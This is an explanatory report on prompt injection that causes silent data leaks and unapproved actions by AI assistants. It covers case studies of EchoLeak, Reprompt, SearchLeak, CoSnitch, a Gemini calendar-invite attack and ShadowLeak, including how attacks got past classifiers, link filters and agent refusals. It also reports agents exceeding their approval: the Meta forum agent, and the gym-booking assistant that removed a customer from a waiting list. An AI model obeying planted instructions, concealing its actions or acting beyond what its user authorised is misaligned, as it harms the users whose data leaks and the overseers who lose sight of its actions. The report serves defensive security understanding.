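# Silent failures from prompt injection: leaked data, bypassed policy and unwanted actions in systems that appear to work normally

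## What a silent failure is and why nothing breaks

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an instruction whose author had no authority to give it. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, which is called the prompt. In a shop's customer-service chatbot, the prompt might combine the shop's instructions, the customer's question and a page from the help files into a single text. If the help page contains a sentence that reads like an order, the model may carry it out.

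Many systems now let the model take actions as well as answer questions. An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads the task, requests an action from other software, reads the result, and continues until it has a final answer. Each request is a tool call, which may search a mailbox, change a customer's record or run a command on a computer. The model only writes the request, and ordinary software around it executes the request with whatever access the agent's owner has set up.

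Governments treat this as a security matter in its own right. On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced joint guidance from six agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) contrasts agents with generative AI, which makes text, images and sound for people to use or act on. Agents act themselves, and the agencies' definition adds that they often do so without continuous human intervention (Digital Watch, *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*). An agent also inherits the weaknesses of the language model at its core, and the Australian Signals Directorate gives prompt injection as an example.

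### From a translation trick to planted text

Prompt injection got its name in September 2022, after Riley Goodside published experiments with GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. He asked it to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence was an instruction to skip the translation and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt, and did so again when he added a warning to his own instructions that the text might contain tricks.

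A day later, the software developer Simon Willison proposed the term "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). He argued that it was a security hole, not just a curiosity, because companies were already selling software that pasted a customer's text underneath fixed instructions. Within the week, users were manipulating a recruitment start-up's Twitter bot, which used GPT-3 to reply to anyone who mentioned remote work. They got it to reveal its instructions and to promise to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work.

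Goodside and the Twitter users typed their text straight to the model, so these were direct injections. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants text in material that the model will read for someone else, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* and tested it on three targets. The first was a chat application they built on OpenAI's models, with tools for searching, reading and sending mail, looking up an address book and keeping notes. The second was Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read whatever page the user had open in the browser. The third was GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers as they type. Text planted in a code package could steer Copilot's suggestions, though much less effectively inside larger programs.

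In the mail test, the agent opened an incoming message containing planted text, looked up the user's contacts and forwarded the text to them, where other agents might read it in turn. On Bing Chat, Microsoft's filter blocked certain instructions when a user typed them but let them through when the model found them on a page. The home-made application returned prepared content and touched no real systems. The researchers demonstrated the attacks without counting success rates, though they reported that their first drafts often worked as intended.

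The user does not have to choose the poisoned material. Many assistants fetch a preview of any link that comes up in a conversation. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "implicit injection" for planted text that enters this way, for instance through a page's title or the description written for search engines. A user who asks for a summary of an article may never see the line that steers the agent.

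### Three tests

A silent failure is a harmful result of prompt injection in which the system reports no error, uses valid permissions and shows its user nothing unusual. Three tests separate it from other security failures:

1. Nobody entitled to approve the result had approved it.
2. Every component did what its makers built it to do. The attacker stole no password and crashed no program.
3. The output that people normally look at appeared normal.

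Goodside's taunt fails the third test because anyone who wanted a French sentence would have noticed. The Twitter bot also fails it because its failure was public. Greshake and colleagues produced both noticeable and silent failures. One planted text made Bing Chat run slow background tasks until it often timed out, which a user would notice. Another made it swap the letters in its search queries for near-identical characters from other alphabets. The queries looked right on the screen, but the searches returned useless results, and the model sometimes made up an answer and cited those results as its sources.

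Real cases meet the tests to different degrees. An attack may need the victim to click a link, or the answer may contain an odd sentence that an alert reader would question. The second test is the hardest to apply, because a company that repairs its product after an attack has in effect conceded that part of it should have worked differently. The first test depends on knowing what people had approved, which they seldom write down in full.

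### A summary request that also sends a file

In a hypothetical case, a purchasing employee has a mail assistant that can read her messages, open her files and send mail in her name. She asks it to summarise her unread mail. One message, from a stranger, contains planted instructions to find her supplier price list and mail it to an outside address. The assistant follows them, then writes the summary.

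| What happens | Login record | Tool log | Her screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| She signs in and asks for a summary | Sign-in from her usual laptop: success | No entry | Her own request |
| The assistant opens her unread mail | No new entry | Read 14 messages: success | A progress message |
| It looks for the price list | No new entry | Search files, open 1 file: success | The same progress message |
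| It mails the list to the outside address | No new entry | Send 1 message with 1 attachment: success | The same progress message |
| It finishes | No new entry | Task complete | An accurate summary of 14 messages |

The login record correctly shows that the user opened the session. The attacker never signed in, so a security team will find no unfamiliar address or failed password attempt in it.

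A tool log records an error when a call is malformed, its target does not exist or the software refuses access. None of that happened here. The price list exists, she may open it, and people in purchasing routinely send attachments to outside companies. The fourth row shows the harmful act, but an approved sending would have left the same entry. The act is suspicious because she asked only for a summary, and someone who reads the tool calls without her request cannot see that mismatch.

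Her screen is the least useful record of the three, because the model writes what appears on it. The summary it shows is correct. She might find the message later in her Sent folder, if the tool keeps a copy there, but she has no reason to look. Lan and colleagues describe the same pattern in a working test agent. The damage occurs in a side effect, a network request partway through the task, while most model safety checks examine the final text. In their runs, all on one small model, most of the successful attacks got past such checks.

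### Permission, authority and the confused deputy

Permission is what the software lets the agent do, while authority is what the people it serves have approved. The mail assistant had permission to send any file to anyone, but on that Monday it had authority only to read fourteen messages and describe them. Software can enforce permission because somebody has written it down as a setting. Authority depends mostly on the wording of a request and on what everybody takes for granted, and no program in the example checks for it.

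Even without an attacker, an AI assistant can take actions that a system permits but its user has not approved. In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that an assistant had reserved gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) noted that the assistant completed the user's task in a way the user had not explicitly approved, and that it could not undo the removal. The booking system accepted the changes, so the assistant technically had permission.

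Prompt injection lets an outsider exploit that gap. Computer security has long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that someone induces to use privileges they lack themselves. The term comes from a story in Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of Tymshare's compiler, a program that turns programmers' code into something the machine can run, could name a file for its debugging notes. Engineers had also given the compiler permission to write to its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging notes. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

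No part of the system had malfunctioned. Hardy points out that the code for writing debugging notes was correct when it was written and became wrong when the engineers added the licence. He attributes the fault to the compiler having permissions from two sources, the user who ran it and its licence, with no way to keep them apart. (Hardy calls these permissions "authority".) Tymshare first added a command that let the compiler specify whose permissions it was using, but soon found that some programs needed more than two such roles. Hardy preferred capabilities. A capability is a single object that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the debugging file, but cannot point it at the billing file because he has no capability for that file.

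The mail assistant fits this description closely. It holds the employee's permissions, and a stranger who has none of them gets it to use them. Hardy's remedy is harder to apply here. In the compiler, one part of the code writes statistics and another writes debugging notes, so a programmer can attach the right permission to each. A language model bases its tool calls on everything it has read, and no line of code shows where the stranger's purpose entered. Lan and colleagues describe the difference in terms of intent. In Hardy's case, the confusion was over whom the compiler was serving, whereas an agent cannot reliably determine what the person it serves meant it to do.

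### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on websites that use the language SQL to query a database. A carelessly written site builds its query by pasting in whatever a visitor types as a username, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can have the database execute it. The fix is a parameterised query, in which the programmer sends the command with a blank in it and the visitor's text separately, and the database treats that text only as a value to fill the blank.

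In September 2022 Willison hoped for a model with one input for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that OpenAI already offered a model with separate fields for the two, and that it still followed instructions planted in the data field. Four days after coining the term, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. By April 2023 he thought the two-input design would be extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to build with the models available then.

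The fullest explanation comes from David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In December 2025, his *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* argued that comparing the two has become dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a cure. Parameterised queries keep commands and values separate in a database, but a language model receives both as tokens and predicts the next one, whoever wrote them. Marking some of the text as data, or training the model to rank its operator's instructions higher, adds a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't have. He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is.

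A program that predicts tokens can still learn to treat marked text differently, and David C accepts that such techniques make attacks harder. His argument is that they can't guarantee protection. A parameterised query stops SQL injection however the attacker words it, while a model's training works for some wordings and fails for others, and an attacker can keep trying new ones. The argument doesn't show how often an attack on a particular product will succeed. Experiments are needed to find that out, and to learn how models judge who is speaking to them. The argument does mean buyers should distrust any product sold as a complete stop to prompt injection. David C advises limiting what a fooled system can do, and not using a language model at all where the remaining risk is too high.

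He also draws on the history of SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases but before most had adopted the fix, and the defaults changed only after a decade of break-ins. He fears that organisations are repeating this pattern by building language models into most of their applications before protecting them. This is a forecast, and it assumes that attackers will find the effort worthwhile.

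### Three kinds of harm

Data exposure is the simplest of the three: information reaches someone who should not have it. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three abilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to text an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. The mail assistant has all three. Greshake and colleagues observed that when an agent opens a web address or runs a search, the request itself can carry data to whoever runs the receiving server. An agent given only tools for reading may therefore still be able to leak data.

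Policy bypass occurs when a model is meant to apply a rule and planted text gets it to grant an exception. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate submits a CV with hidden text that secures an interview. No file leaves the company and the system makes no unusual call. The harmful result is an ordinary output, a favourable score that looks like any other. To find out that the score was undeserved, a recruiter would have to reread the CV, including the hidden text.

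The third kind is the unintended action, a change that nobody with authority wanted, such as a deleted record, an installed program or a message sent in someone's name. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that monitors a mailbox and receives phishing emails containing planted text, which causes the agent to download malware. The evidence lasts longer in this case because the program is on the machine, but the log will show that it was installed by an agent with permission to install software.

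One attack can cause several of these failures at once. In the invented example, the unwanted action was sending the price list in a message, and the loss to the company was the exposure of its prices.

### Meta, March 2026: similar harm with no attacker

Harm of this sort is not proof of an attack. In March 2026 The Information reported, based on internal messages and an incident report, that an AI agent had set off a major security alert at Meta. An employee had asked a technical question on an internal forum. A software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse the question, and the agent posted an answer without the engineer's approval. According to Futurism, another employee acted on the answer, which contained inaccurate information, and as a result engineers without the necessary clearance could see large amounts of company and user data for almost two hours. ITPro's *Meta engineer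 trusted advice from an AI agent* gives the length of the exposure as over two hours. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", the second-highest level on its scale.

Meta said that "no user data was mishandled", and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* relays the company's statement that it had no evidence of anyone exploiting the access. The press reports mention no planted text, so this was not a prompt injection, but it still comes close to meeting the three tests. Nobody had approved the exposure. The agent had permission to post on the forum but lacked the authority to do so, and its post read like any other technical advice. However, Meta discovered the problem within hours, which the purchasing department in the invented example could not expect to do.

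Who was at fault is disputed. Meta's spokesperson stressed that the agent had only answered a question, that a notice identified it as automated, and that an engineer who knew better or made other checks would have avoided the problem. Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, told ITPro that this was what made the case notable, because the agent needed no privileged access, only a person who trusted its output. Both accounts describe the same mechanism, in which the deputy was a person who had permission to change who could see the data and did so on the advice of a program that lacked that permission. The wrong advice was an accident, but an attacker who could plant text where the agent would read it could have tried to choose the advice.

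## An email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak company data

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that companies buy to answer employees' questions from their mail, files and chats. More than 10,000 businesses were using it by mid-2024. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research department of Aim Security, told Microsoft that one email from any outside address could make Copilot send out private text from an employee's session. Aim Labs called the attack EchoLeak. Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and the details became public on 11 June.

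Microsoft registered the flaw as CVE-2025-32711, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10. The fullest account is *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, by the head of the research team, Ravia (2025). "Zero-click" means that the victim does not have to click on anything, although she does have to keep using Copilot.

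### From the inbox to the answer

When an employee asks Copilot a question, it first searches the emails, stored files, shared company sites and Teams chats she is allowed to open. It puts the passages that seem most relevant into the prompt with her question, and the language model writes an answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Anyone who knows an employee's address can add text to the mailbox Copilot searches by sending her an email, even though only employees can ask Copilot questions.

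The email first had to get past a classifier, a separate program meant to recognise prompt injections and keep them away from the model. The email passed because it read like a request to its human recipient and never mentioned AI. Business mail is full of such requests, so a classifier strict enough to stop this one would probably stop a lot of genuine mail too. Ravia adds that developers have few good collections of real attacks to train a classifier on. He considers detecting such an email inherently difficult, "though not completely unattainable".

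The email then had to turn up in a search. It covered several everyday office subjects, including onboarding new staff and leave of absence, so that a question about any of them might retrieve it. The researchers did not know in detail how Microsoft's retrieval worked, but in their tests Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics. Ravia gives no success rate.

Suppose an employee asks how much parental leave she can take. Copilot retrieves the leave policy, some of her correspondence with HR and a passage from the stranger's email, and puts all three into one prompt. The planted passage contains an instruction to write the most sensitive item in the prompt into a web address. The model follows it and also answers her question about leave.

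### How the text got out

Copilot could not send mail on its own, so the attacker had to get the private text out through Copilot's answer. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a notation that the chat window turns into headings, links and pictures. If the model put the private text in the address of a link to the attacker's server, the server would receive the text when the employee clicked the link.

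Microsoft had anticipated this and used a filter to remove links to outside sites from Copilot's answers before the employee saw them. But the filter did not recognise a second, less common way of writing links in Markdown.

A picture works better for the attacker because a browser requests it automatically when it displays the page. The filter also covered pictures, but it missed them too when the answer used the less common notation. However, Microsoft's page had a content security policy, which lists the sites from which the browser may load pictures, so the browser would not load one from an unknown server.

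The list included many of Microsoft's own domains, one of which belonged to Teams and ran a service that fetches content from other addresses on request. The browser requested the picture from Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams forwarded the request to the attacker's server with the private text still in the address. The researchers had earlier found a similar route through SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared company sites, but it worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site.

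All of these controls relied on indirect checks, and none examined whether an address contained something from the employee's files. The browser, for example, checked which server it was contacting but could not detect that this server would contact another.

Copilot can also cite the documents behind an answer, which might have drawn the employee's attention to the strange email. The planted text included an instruction not to mention the email, and the model followed it. Reddy and Gujral (2025) write in *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public documents, that the victim would have taken the result for a broken link or picture. This is an inference, since they did not run the attack. The company's network records would probably not have helped either, because they would show an employee's browser contacting Teams.

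### Which data the attacker could reach

The attack could take anything in the model's prompt. Ravia lists the whole chat history, whatever Copilot had fetched to answer the questions, and details that the software loads in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. This is much less than the whole mailbox. The attacker could not choose what the employee asked about, and so could get only the most sensitive item that her questions brought up.

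The email could leak only data that she had access to, because a file she could not open would never enter her prompt. According to heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*, Copilot gives each employee access only to her own data, although this can include sensitive material. The same email would therefore have put far more data at risk in a finance director's mailbox than in a trainee's.

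Copilot was a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. The permission check worked as Microsoft designed it and confirmed that the employee was entitled to read the file, but it did not address whether a stranger's email should have any influence over what happened to the file afterwards.

Ravia proposes the term "LLM scope violation" for cases in which untrusted text directs a model to trusted data. Willison (2025), in a blog post, sees no need for the term. He calls EchoLeak an extended variant of leaks that researchers had already found in a dozen products, with the same cause as every other prompt injection. Reddy and Gujral treat EchoLeak as the point at which prompt injection stopped being largely theoretical. Willison's account fits the earlier demonstrations better, but EchoLeak went further than most of them because the victim did not have to point Copilot at the attacker's material.

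The official scores differ too. The vulnerability record that GCVE (2025) reproduces lists a 9.3 from Microsoft and a 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Microsoft assumed that the damage extended beyond the flawed component and that an attacker could also alter some data. The NVD assumed neither. The first disagreement is about where the system boundary lies, since the NVD in effect treated Copilot and the mailbox as a single system.

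Reddy and Gujral propose separating internal from external text by having Copilot answer from internal sources by default and use mail from outsiders only if the employee asks for it. The stranger's email would then never have been in the same prompt as the question about parental leave. However, Copilot would also miss relevant messages from customers and suppliers. Microsoft's fixes reportedly included options to restrict the use of outside mail in certain contexts.

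### Was there a technical fault?

A silent failure requires that every component did what its makers built it to do. EchoLeak meets this test only in part.

The model followed a clear instruction in its prompt, as Microsoft normally wanted it to, so engineers had no faulty line of code to correct. The retrieval software and the permission check also worked as intended.

Microsoft built the link filter to remove outside links, but it let some through. The list of permitted sites is a less clear case of failure, because the browser enforced it exactly as written. But the list was meant to keep out unknown servers, and it cannot do that if a site on it will contact any server a visitor names. When an outsider exploits such a site, security engineers call it server-side request forgery, a problem much older than language models.

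The private text could therefore leave only because of conventional weaknesses, which Microsoft could repair without a better model. It did so on its own servers. In its advisory, copied in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft stated that it had fully mitigated the flaw and that customers did not need to do anything. An accurate description of EchoLeak includes both these weaknesses and the fact that the model followed the email's instructions, which even a perfect link filter would not have prevented.

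The catalogue of vulnerabilities has no category that fits that half of the problem well. Microsoft described EchoLeak as "AI command injection". INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, filed it under command injection in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), while the GCVE record now uses the broader class of injection. Both classes cover failures to neutralise special elements, as in SQL injection, but an email in plain English contains no such elements.

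Nobody has reported that criminals used EchoLeak. Microsoft's advisory lists "No" under exploitation, CISA recorded "none", and Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Victims would have had little to report, so the lack of reports from them is weaker evidence than usual. Microsoft's statement is stronger evidence because the stolen text would have passed through its own Teams service, but the one-word entry in its advisory doesn't explain what the company checked.

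### Reprompt: a link that fills in the question

In January 2026 the data security company Varonis reported a way to leak data from Copilot Personal, the consumer version of the assistant. Like many AI sites, Copilot accepted links that filled in the prompt box with a question when the page opened. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes how an attacker could replace the question with instructions. A single click on a genuine Microsoft link made Copilot follow those instructions in the victim's signed-in session, as if the victim had typed them.

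The instructions made Copilot request web addresses that contained personal data. Microsoft had two safeguards against this. Copilot generally would not fetch an address without a reason, but misleading wording overcame this. Copilot could also remove sensitive data from an address before fetching it, but this applied only to the initial request. When the researchers tested it with a dummy secret, Copilot removed the secret from the first request and sent it in the second.

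The attacker's server could reply to each request with a new instruction, so the original link revealed little about what the attacker would take. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reported that the researchers obtained the user's name, location and details from past chats. The exchange continued after the user closed the chat.

Varonis notified Microsoft on 31 August 2025, and the fix came on 13 January 2026, according to Red Hot Cyber. Two days later, Malwarebytes' *“Reprompt” attack lets attackers steal data from Microsoft Copilot* (2026) found no evidence that anyone had used the attack in the wild. The support here is weaker than for EchoLeak because Varonis' report gives no CVE number and does not say whether anyone had done so.

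### SearchLeak: the same entrance in the company product

Varonis wrote at the time that Reprompt did not affect companies using Microsoft 365 Copilot. Five months later, it reported a way to leak data from that product, and its researchers said they were surprised that the link technique worked there too. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes three weaknesses, all of which the attack needed.

The first was the link to Copilot's search page, which accepted a search phrase in its address and passed it to the model. The model would follow instructions in the phrase as well as search for words. When an employee clicked the attacker's link, Copilot searched her mail and gave an answer containing a picture whose address included what the search had found.

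The second weakness was timing. Microsoft's software converted any picture code in an answer into harmless plain text, but only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displays an answer as Copilot writes it, so it had already requested the picture before the conversion took place.

The third was Bing, Microsoft's search engine. The content security policy allowed pictures from Bing, which has a feature that fetches a picture from any address to search for similar ones. Bing therefore passed the data on to the attacker, much as Teams had in EchoLeak.

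In the demonstration, Varonis extracted the title of an email, which can be sensitive because services often put one-time login codes there. Varonis says that files an employee might have access to, such as salary information and acquisition plans, are also at risk. Again, the attacker could reach only what the employee could access, but had more choice within that limit than in EchoLeak because the link specified what Copilot should search for.

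SearchLeak was also easier to notice, because the employee would see Copilot working on a search she had not requested, and the answer might look odd. By then, however, the data would already have leaked.

Microsoft's 4 June advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), rates the flaw Critical but scores it at 6.5, partly because the victim has to click a link. Microsoft again stated that it had fully mitigated the flaw and knew of no exploitation. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* describes a research demonstration with no reports of use in real attacks.

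### Do patches leave the cause in place?

Bing was already on the list of permitted sites that Ravia published in 2025. Nobody has shown that the Bing route worked then, but Microsoft evidently did not remove every site that could be used the same way when it fixed the Teams route. Microsoft runs many services, and a single one that can pass data to an attacker from a permitted domain is enough to defeat the list.

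A fourth leak followed in August. In Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), a link to Copilot Personal again carried the attacker's instructions, and an undocumented setting in the link made them run as soon as the page loaded. The researchers learned of the setting by repeatedly asking Copilot why a prompt could not run automatically; one of its explanations named it. In their tests, the instructions retrieved an email containing a password from a connected Gmail account. The data left when Copilot fetched a web address, which it also does whenever someone asks it to summarise a page.

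The second part of CoSnitch needed no special link. When a user asked Copilot to summarise a web page containing planted text, Copilot stored a lasting instruction in its memory of that user and returned a plausible summary. The instruction stayed in force, even after password changes, until the user found and deleted it. Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, Microsoft fixed it on 18 August 2026, and Varonis saw no evidence of exploitation.

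| Leak | Product | How the attacker's text got in | How the data got out | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | An email that Copilot retrieved | A picture address, passed on by Teams | May 2025 |
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | A link that supplied the prompt | Web addresses that Copilot fetched | January 2026 |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | A link that supplied the search phrase | A picture address, passed on by Bing | By June 2026 |
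| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | A link that supplied the prompt | Web addresses that Copilot fetched | August 2026 |

The ways data left Copilot suggest that Microsoft keeps blocking individual routes without fixing the underlying cause. Data left twice through an image and a Microsoft server, and twice through Copilot's page fetching. The three link attacks also relied on a design fault in how instructions reached the model. The product presented the attacker's words as the user's own request, so even a model that ignored instructions in every email and web page would have followed them. The ordinary fix is to display the text and run nothing until the user confirms it. By the time of CoSnitch, a link without the undocumented setting did only fill in the box and wait.

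EchoLeak and the memory attack in CoSnitch were indirect injections, and repairing link filters and site lists does not stop a model from following planted text. Copilot Personal still followed such text when Varonis reported the memory attack, seven months after Microsoft had repaired EchoLeak, but it is a different product from Microsoft 365 Copilot. None of the later leaks showed how Microsoft 365 Copilot would now respond to another carefully worded email.

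The number of leaks is weak evidence of a lasting cause. Three of the four were reported by a single company that sells data protection and was looking for this kind of flaw, and conventional software also has repeated leaks. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21521* (2026) and STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26136* (2026) record two more information leaks in Copilot products, in January and March 2026, but the descriptions are too brief to tell whether prompt injection was involved, so they should not be added to the count. The case for a lasting cause rests mainly on David C's argument about how language models process text. The leaks also show that a large product has many ways for data to leave, and its maker may not know them all.

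The patches were still useful because each one stopped a working attack before anyone was known to have used it against a customer. But they took about four months for EchoLeak, four and a half for Reprompt and eight for CoSnitch, and anyone else who found the same attack in that time could have used it.

Page fetching is the hardest leak route to close, because people want Copilot to read web pages for them. A leak through Google's Gemini that began with a calendar invitation also used only ordinary product features. When data can leak through a product feature, the maker has to restrict what the assistant may do after it reads a stranger's text, and customers lose some of the convenience they paid for.

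## A calendar invitation that made Gemini copy out private meetings

Gemini, Google's AI assistant, can read a user's Google Calendar and add events to it. In January 2026 the security company Miggo disclosed that an attacker could exploit both abilities by sending one invitation. Miggo's *Weaponizing Calendar Invites* describes how Gemini copied details of private meetings into a new Google Calendar event. In many companies, the attacker could open that event.

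Researchers had attacked Gemini through invitations before Miggo's attack. OECD's *Google Gemini AI Exploited via Calendar Invite Prompt Injection* (2025) records a demonstration in which planted text let them access a user's emails and location and control devices in the home. A user may notice a device switching itself on, but Miggo's attack left far fewer signs.

### From the invitation to the new event

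The attacker created an event, wrote instructions in its description and invited the user. The user did not necessarily have to accept. According to *The Google Calendar Setting That Could Put You at Risk* (Captain, 2026), Google Calendar often adds invitations to the schedule as soon as they arrive, although users can change this setting.

The attacker's text had no effect until the user asked Gemini an ordinary question, such as whether she was free on Saturday. To answer, Gemini loaded her events with their titles, times, attendees and descriptions, and so read the attacker's text too. It then summarised all her meetings on a chosen day, including the private ones, and put the summary in the description of a new event. It told her that the time slot was free.

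The attacker had written that reply in advance, so it could be wrong. A user who remembered a meeting on that Saturday might have checked her calendar and found the new event. Miggo does not report how often the attack worked.

Google already had a separate model for detecting malicious prompts, but it did not stop this one. The planted text read like a request a user might make, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 19 January that the attack needed no malicious code. Miggo argues that filters looking for suspicious strings cannot handle such a case, because the harm depends on who is asking and what Gemini can do.

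### Why the attacker could read it

In an organisation that uses Google's office software, an administrator chooses how much of each other's calendars colleagues can see by default: nothing, only whether someone is free or busy, or all information. The default applies to everyone who has not changed their own settings. Eastern Michigan University, for example, told its users that their default let others view all event details.

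Even at the most open level, users can mark individual events as private. Suppose a finance manager has a private meeting with a possible buyer of the company, and a colleague cannot read the details. The private setting applies only to that event, not to copies of its details. If Gemini writes the buyer's name into a new event with the default visibility, the colleague can read the name there.

If colleagues can see only free or busy times, they would see the new event as just another busy slot. Administrators can separately limit outsiders to free or busy times. Miggo says only that the attacker could see the event "in many enterprise calendar configurations", without saying which ones or whether the attacker was a colleague. The default settings best fit an attack by a dishonest colleague or someone who had taken over a colleague's account. An outsider could read the event only if the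 company shared much more. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* leaves out Miggo's qualification, making the exposure sound more general than it was.

### A leak made of ordinary features

People send invitations to strangers every day, and event descriptions are meant to be read. Users want Gemini to check their calendars and create events for them. Companies share calendars so that staff can arrange meetings. The permission check also worked correctly, because the user was allowed to read her private meetings and add an event.

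EchoLeak also depended on conventional weaknesses in Microsoft's software, but Miggo reports no such weaknesses in Google Calendar. The Calendar case is therefore a clearer example than EchoLeak of an attack in which every component worked as intended, although Google accepted that the result was a vulnerability and fixed it.

An assistant can leak data through any place where it can write and an attacker can read, such as a calendar event, a shared document, a customer record or a comment on a support request. A company could overlook this when deciding what an assistant may do, because creating an event does not look like sending data. It might remove the assistant's access to email and the web and believe that nothing could get out. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News about another attack, in which researchers got assistants to reveal their hidden instructions through form fields,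 the security company Praetorian warned that any field, log, database entry or file an assistant can write to may become a leak channel, however tightly a company controls the chat window.

### What the user, the administrator and a network monitor could see

The table follows Miggo's attack and assumes the administrator has the records Google now describes. "Network monitor" means the software or staff watching traffic on the company's own network.

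| When | User | Calendar administrator | Network monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invitation arrives | A new event, with the planted text if she opens it | The same event, if the administrator opens her calendar | At most, ordinary traffic with Google |
| She asks about her day | Her own question | Possibly an entry showing that she used Gemini | Ordinary traffic with Google |
| Gemini writes the summary | A harmless reply, and another event on her calendar | A new event under her name, usually logged within half an hour | Ordinary traffic with Google |
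| The attacker opens the new event | Nothing | Probably nothing | At most, a colleague using Google Calendar |

The user had the best chance of discovering the leak. Both events stayed on her calendar until someone deleted them, and the second contained the stolen summary in plain words, but its title suggested an empty slot, so she had little reason to open it. Gemini can tell users that it has excluded suspicious content, but Google says these notices appear when its safeguards detect a threat, so an undetected attack produces no notice.

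The administrator could read both events, because Google gives certain administrators access to all event details regardless of how users share their calendars. But someone would have to know which of thousands of events to open. Google's *Calendar log events* lists fields for the person who acted, the event's title and visibility, whether an AI agent performed the action, and whether the user approved it. An event created by an agent without approval, just after a simple question, would be worth checking. Google currently identifies the agent's product only for Workspace Studio, its tool for building automated workflows. It does not say when it introduced these fields, so an administrator may not have had them at the time of Miggo's test.

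The calendar log records changes. None of Google's example entries covers a colleague opening an event to read it, so the log probably did not record the attacker obtaining the data.

Gemini's own logs would add little. Google's *Gemini for Workspace log events* lists fields for the user, the type of action, the application and the time, but none for the question or the answer. Google's *Gemini in Workspace Apps Activity Events* covers up to 180 days of history and includes the Gemini app but not Calendar. An administrator could learn that the user had talked to Gemini on a certain morning, but could also learn this by asking her.

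The network monitor had the least chance of detecting the leak, because all the traffic went to Google, which is normal in a company that uses Google's software. If the attacker read the event from home, their connection never crossed the company's network.

### ShadowLeak: data that left from OpenAI's servers

The calendar attack left the stolen text in the company's own calendar. *ShadowLeak*, by another security company, Radware, describes an attack that left the victim's organisation with much less to examine. Radware demonstrated it in 2025 against Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends five to 30 minutes reading web pages and documents and then writes a report. Users can connect Deep Research to other services, including Gmail.

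The attacker sent one email, which could contain instructions in letters too small or too pale for a person to notice. In Radware's example, the user later asked Deep Research to study the day's mail about a new employee. The agent read the attacker's email and a genuine one from the personnel department. It then opened a web address on the attacker's server and included the employee's name and home address in the request. The agent did not ask the user to confirm the request, and nothing about it appeared on her screen.

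OpenAI's safeguards stopped the first attempts. The agent refused some requests, and it treated the attacker's web address as suspicious and searched for information about it instead of opening it. Later versions of the attack sometimes got the agent to open the address, but without the personal data. ChatGPT displayed parts of its reasoning, which helped the researchers see what was blocking them. In the version that worked, the agent disguised the data before sending it, so the software that handled the request did not recognise it as a name and address. Radware reports a 100% success rate in repeated tests but does not say how many it ran.

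According to Radware, the data left from OpenAI's cloud because the agent's browsing tool runs there. Radware also says that OpenAI acknowledged the vulnerability and marked it as resolved, but this does not by itself confirm that the data took this route. The claim does fit how Deep Research works, since it browses the web from OpenAI's servers and not from the user's laptop.

Where a leak starts determines whose equipment can record it. In EchoLeak, the request came from the employee's browser, so her company could have recorded it. In ShadowLeak, her computer communicated only with ChatGPT, so the request to the attacker bypassed her browser's security policy, the monitoring software on her laptop and the company's web gateway, which inspects traffic leaving its network. An investigator who searched the company's web logs for the attacker's address would find nothing, and might wrongly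 conclude that no data had gone there.

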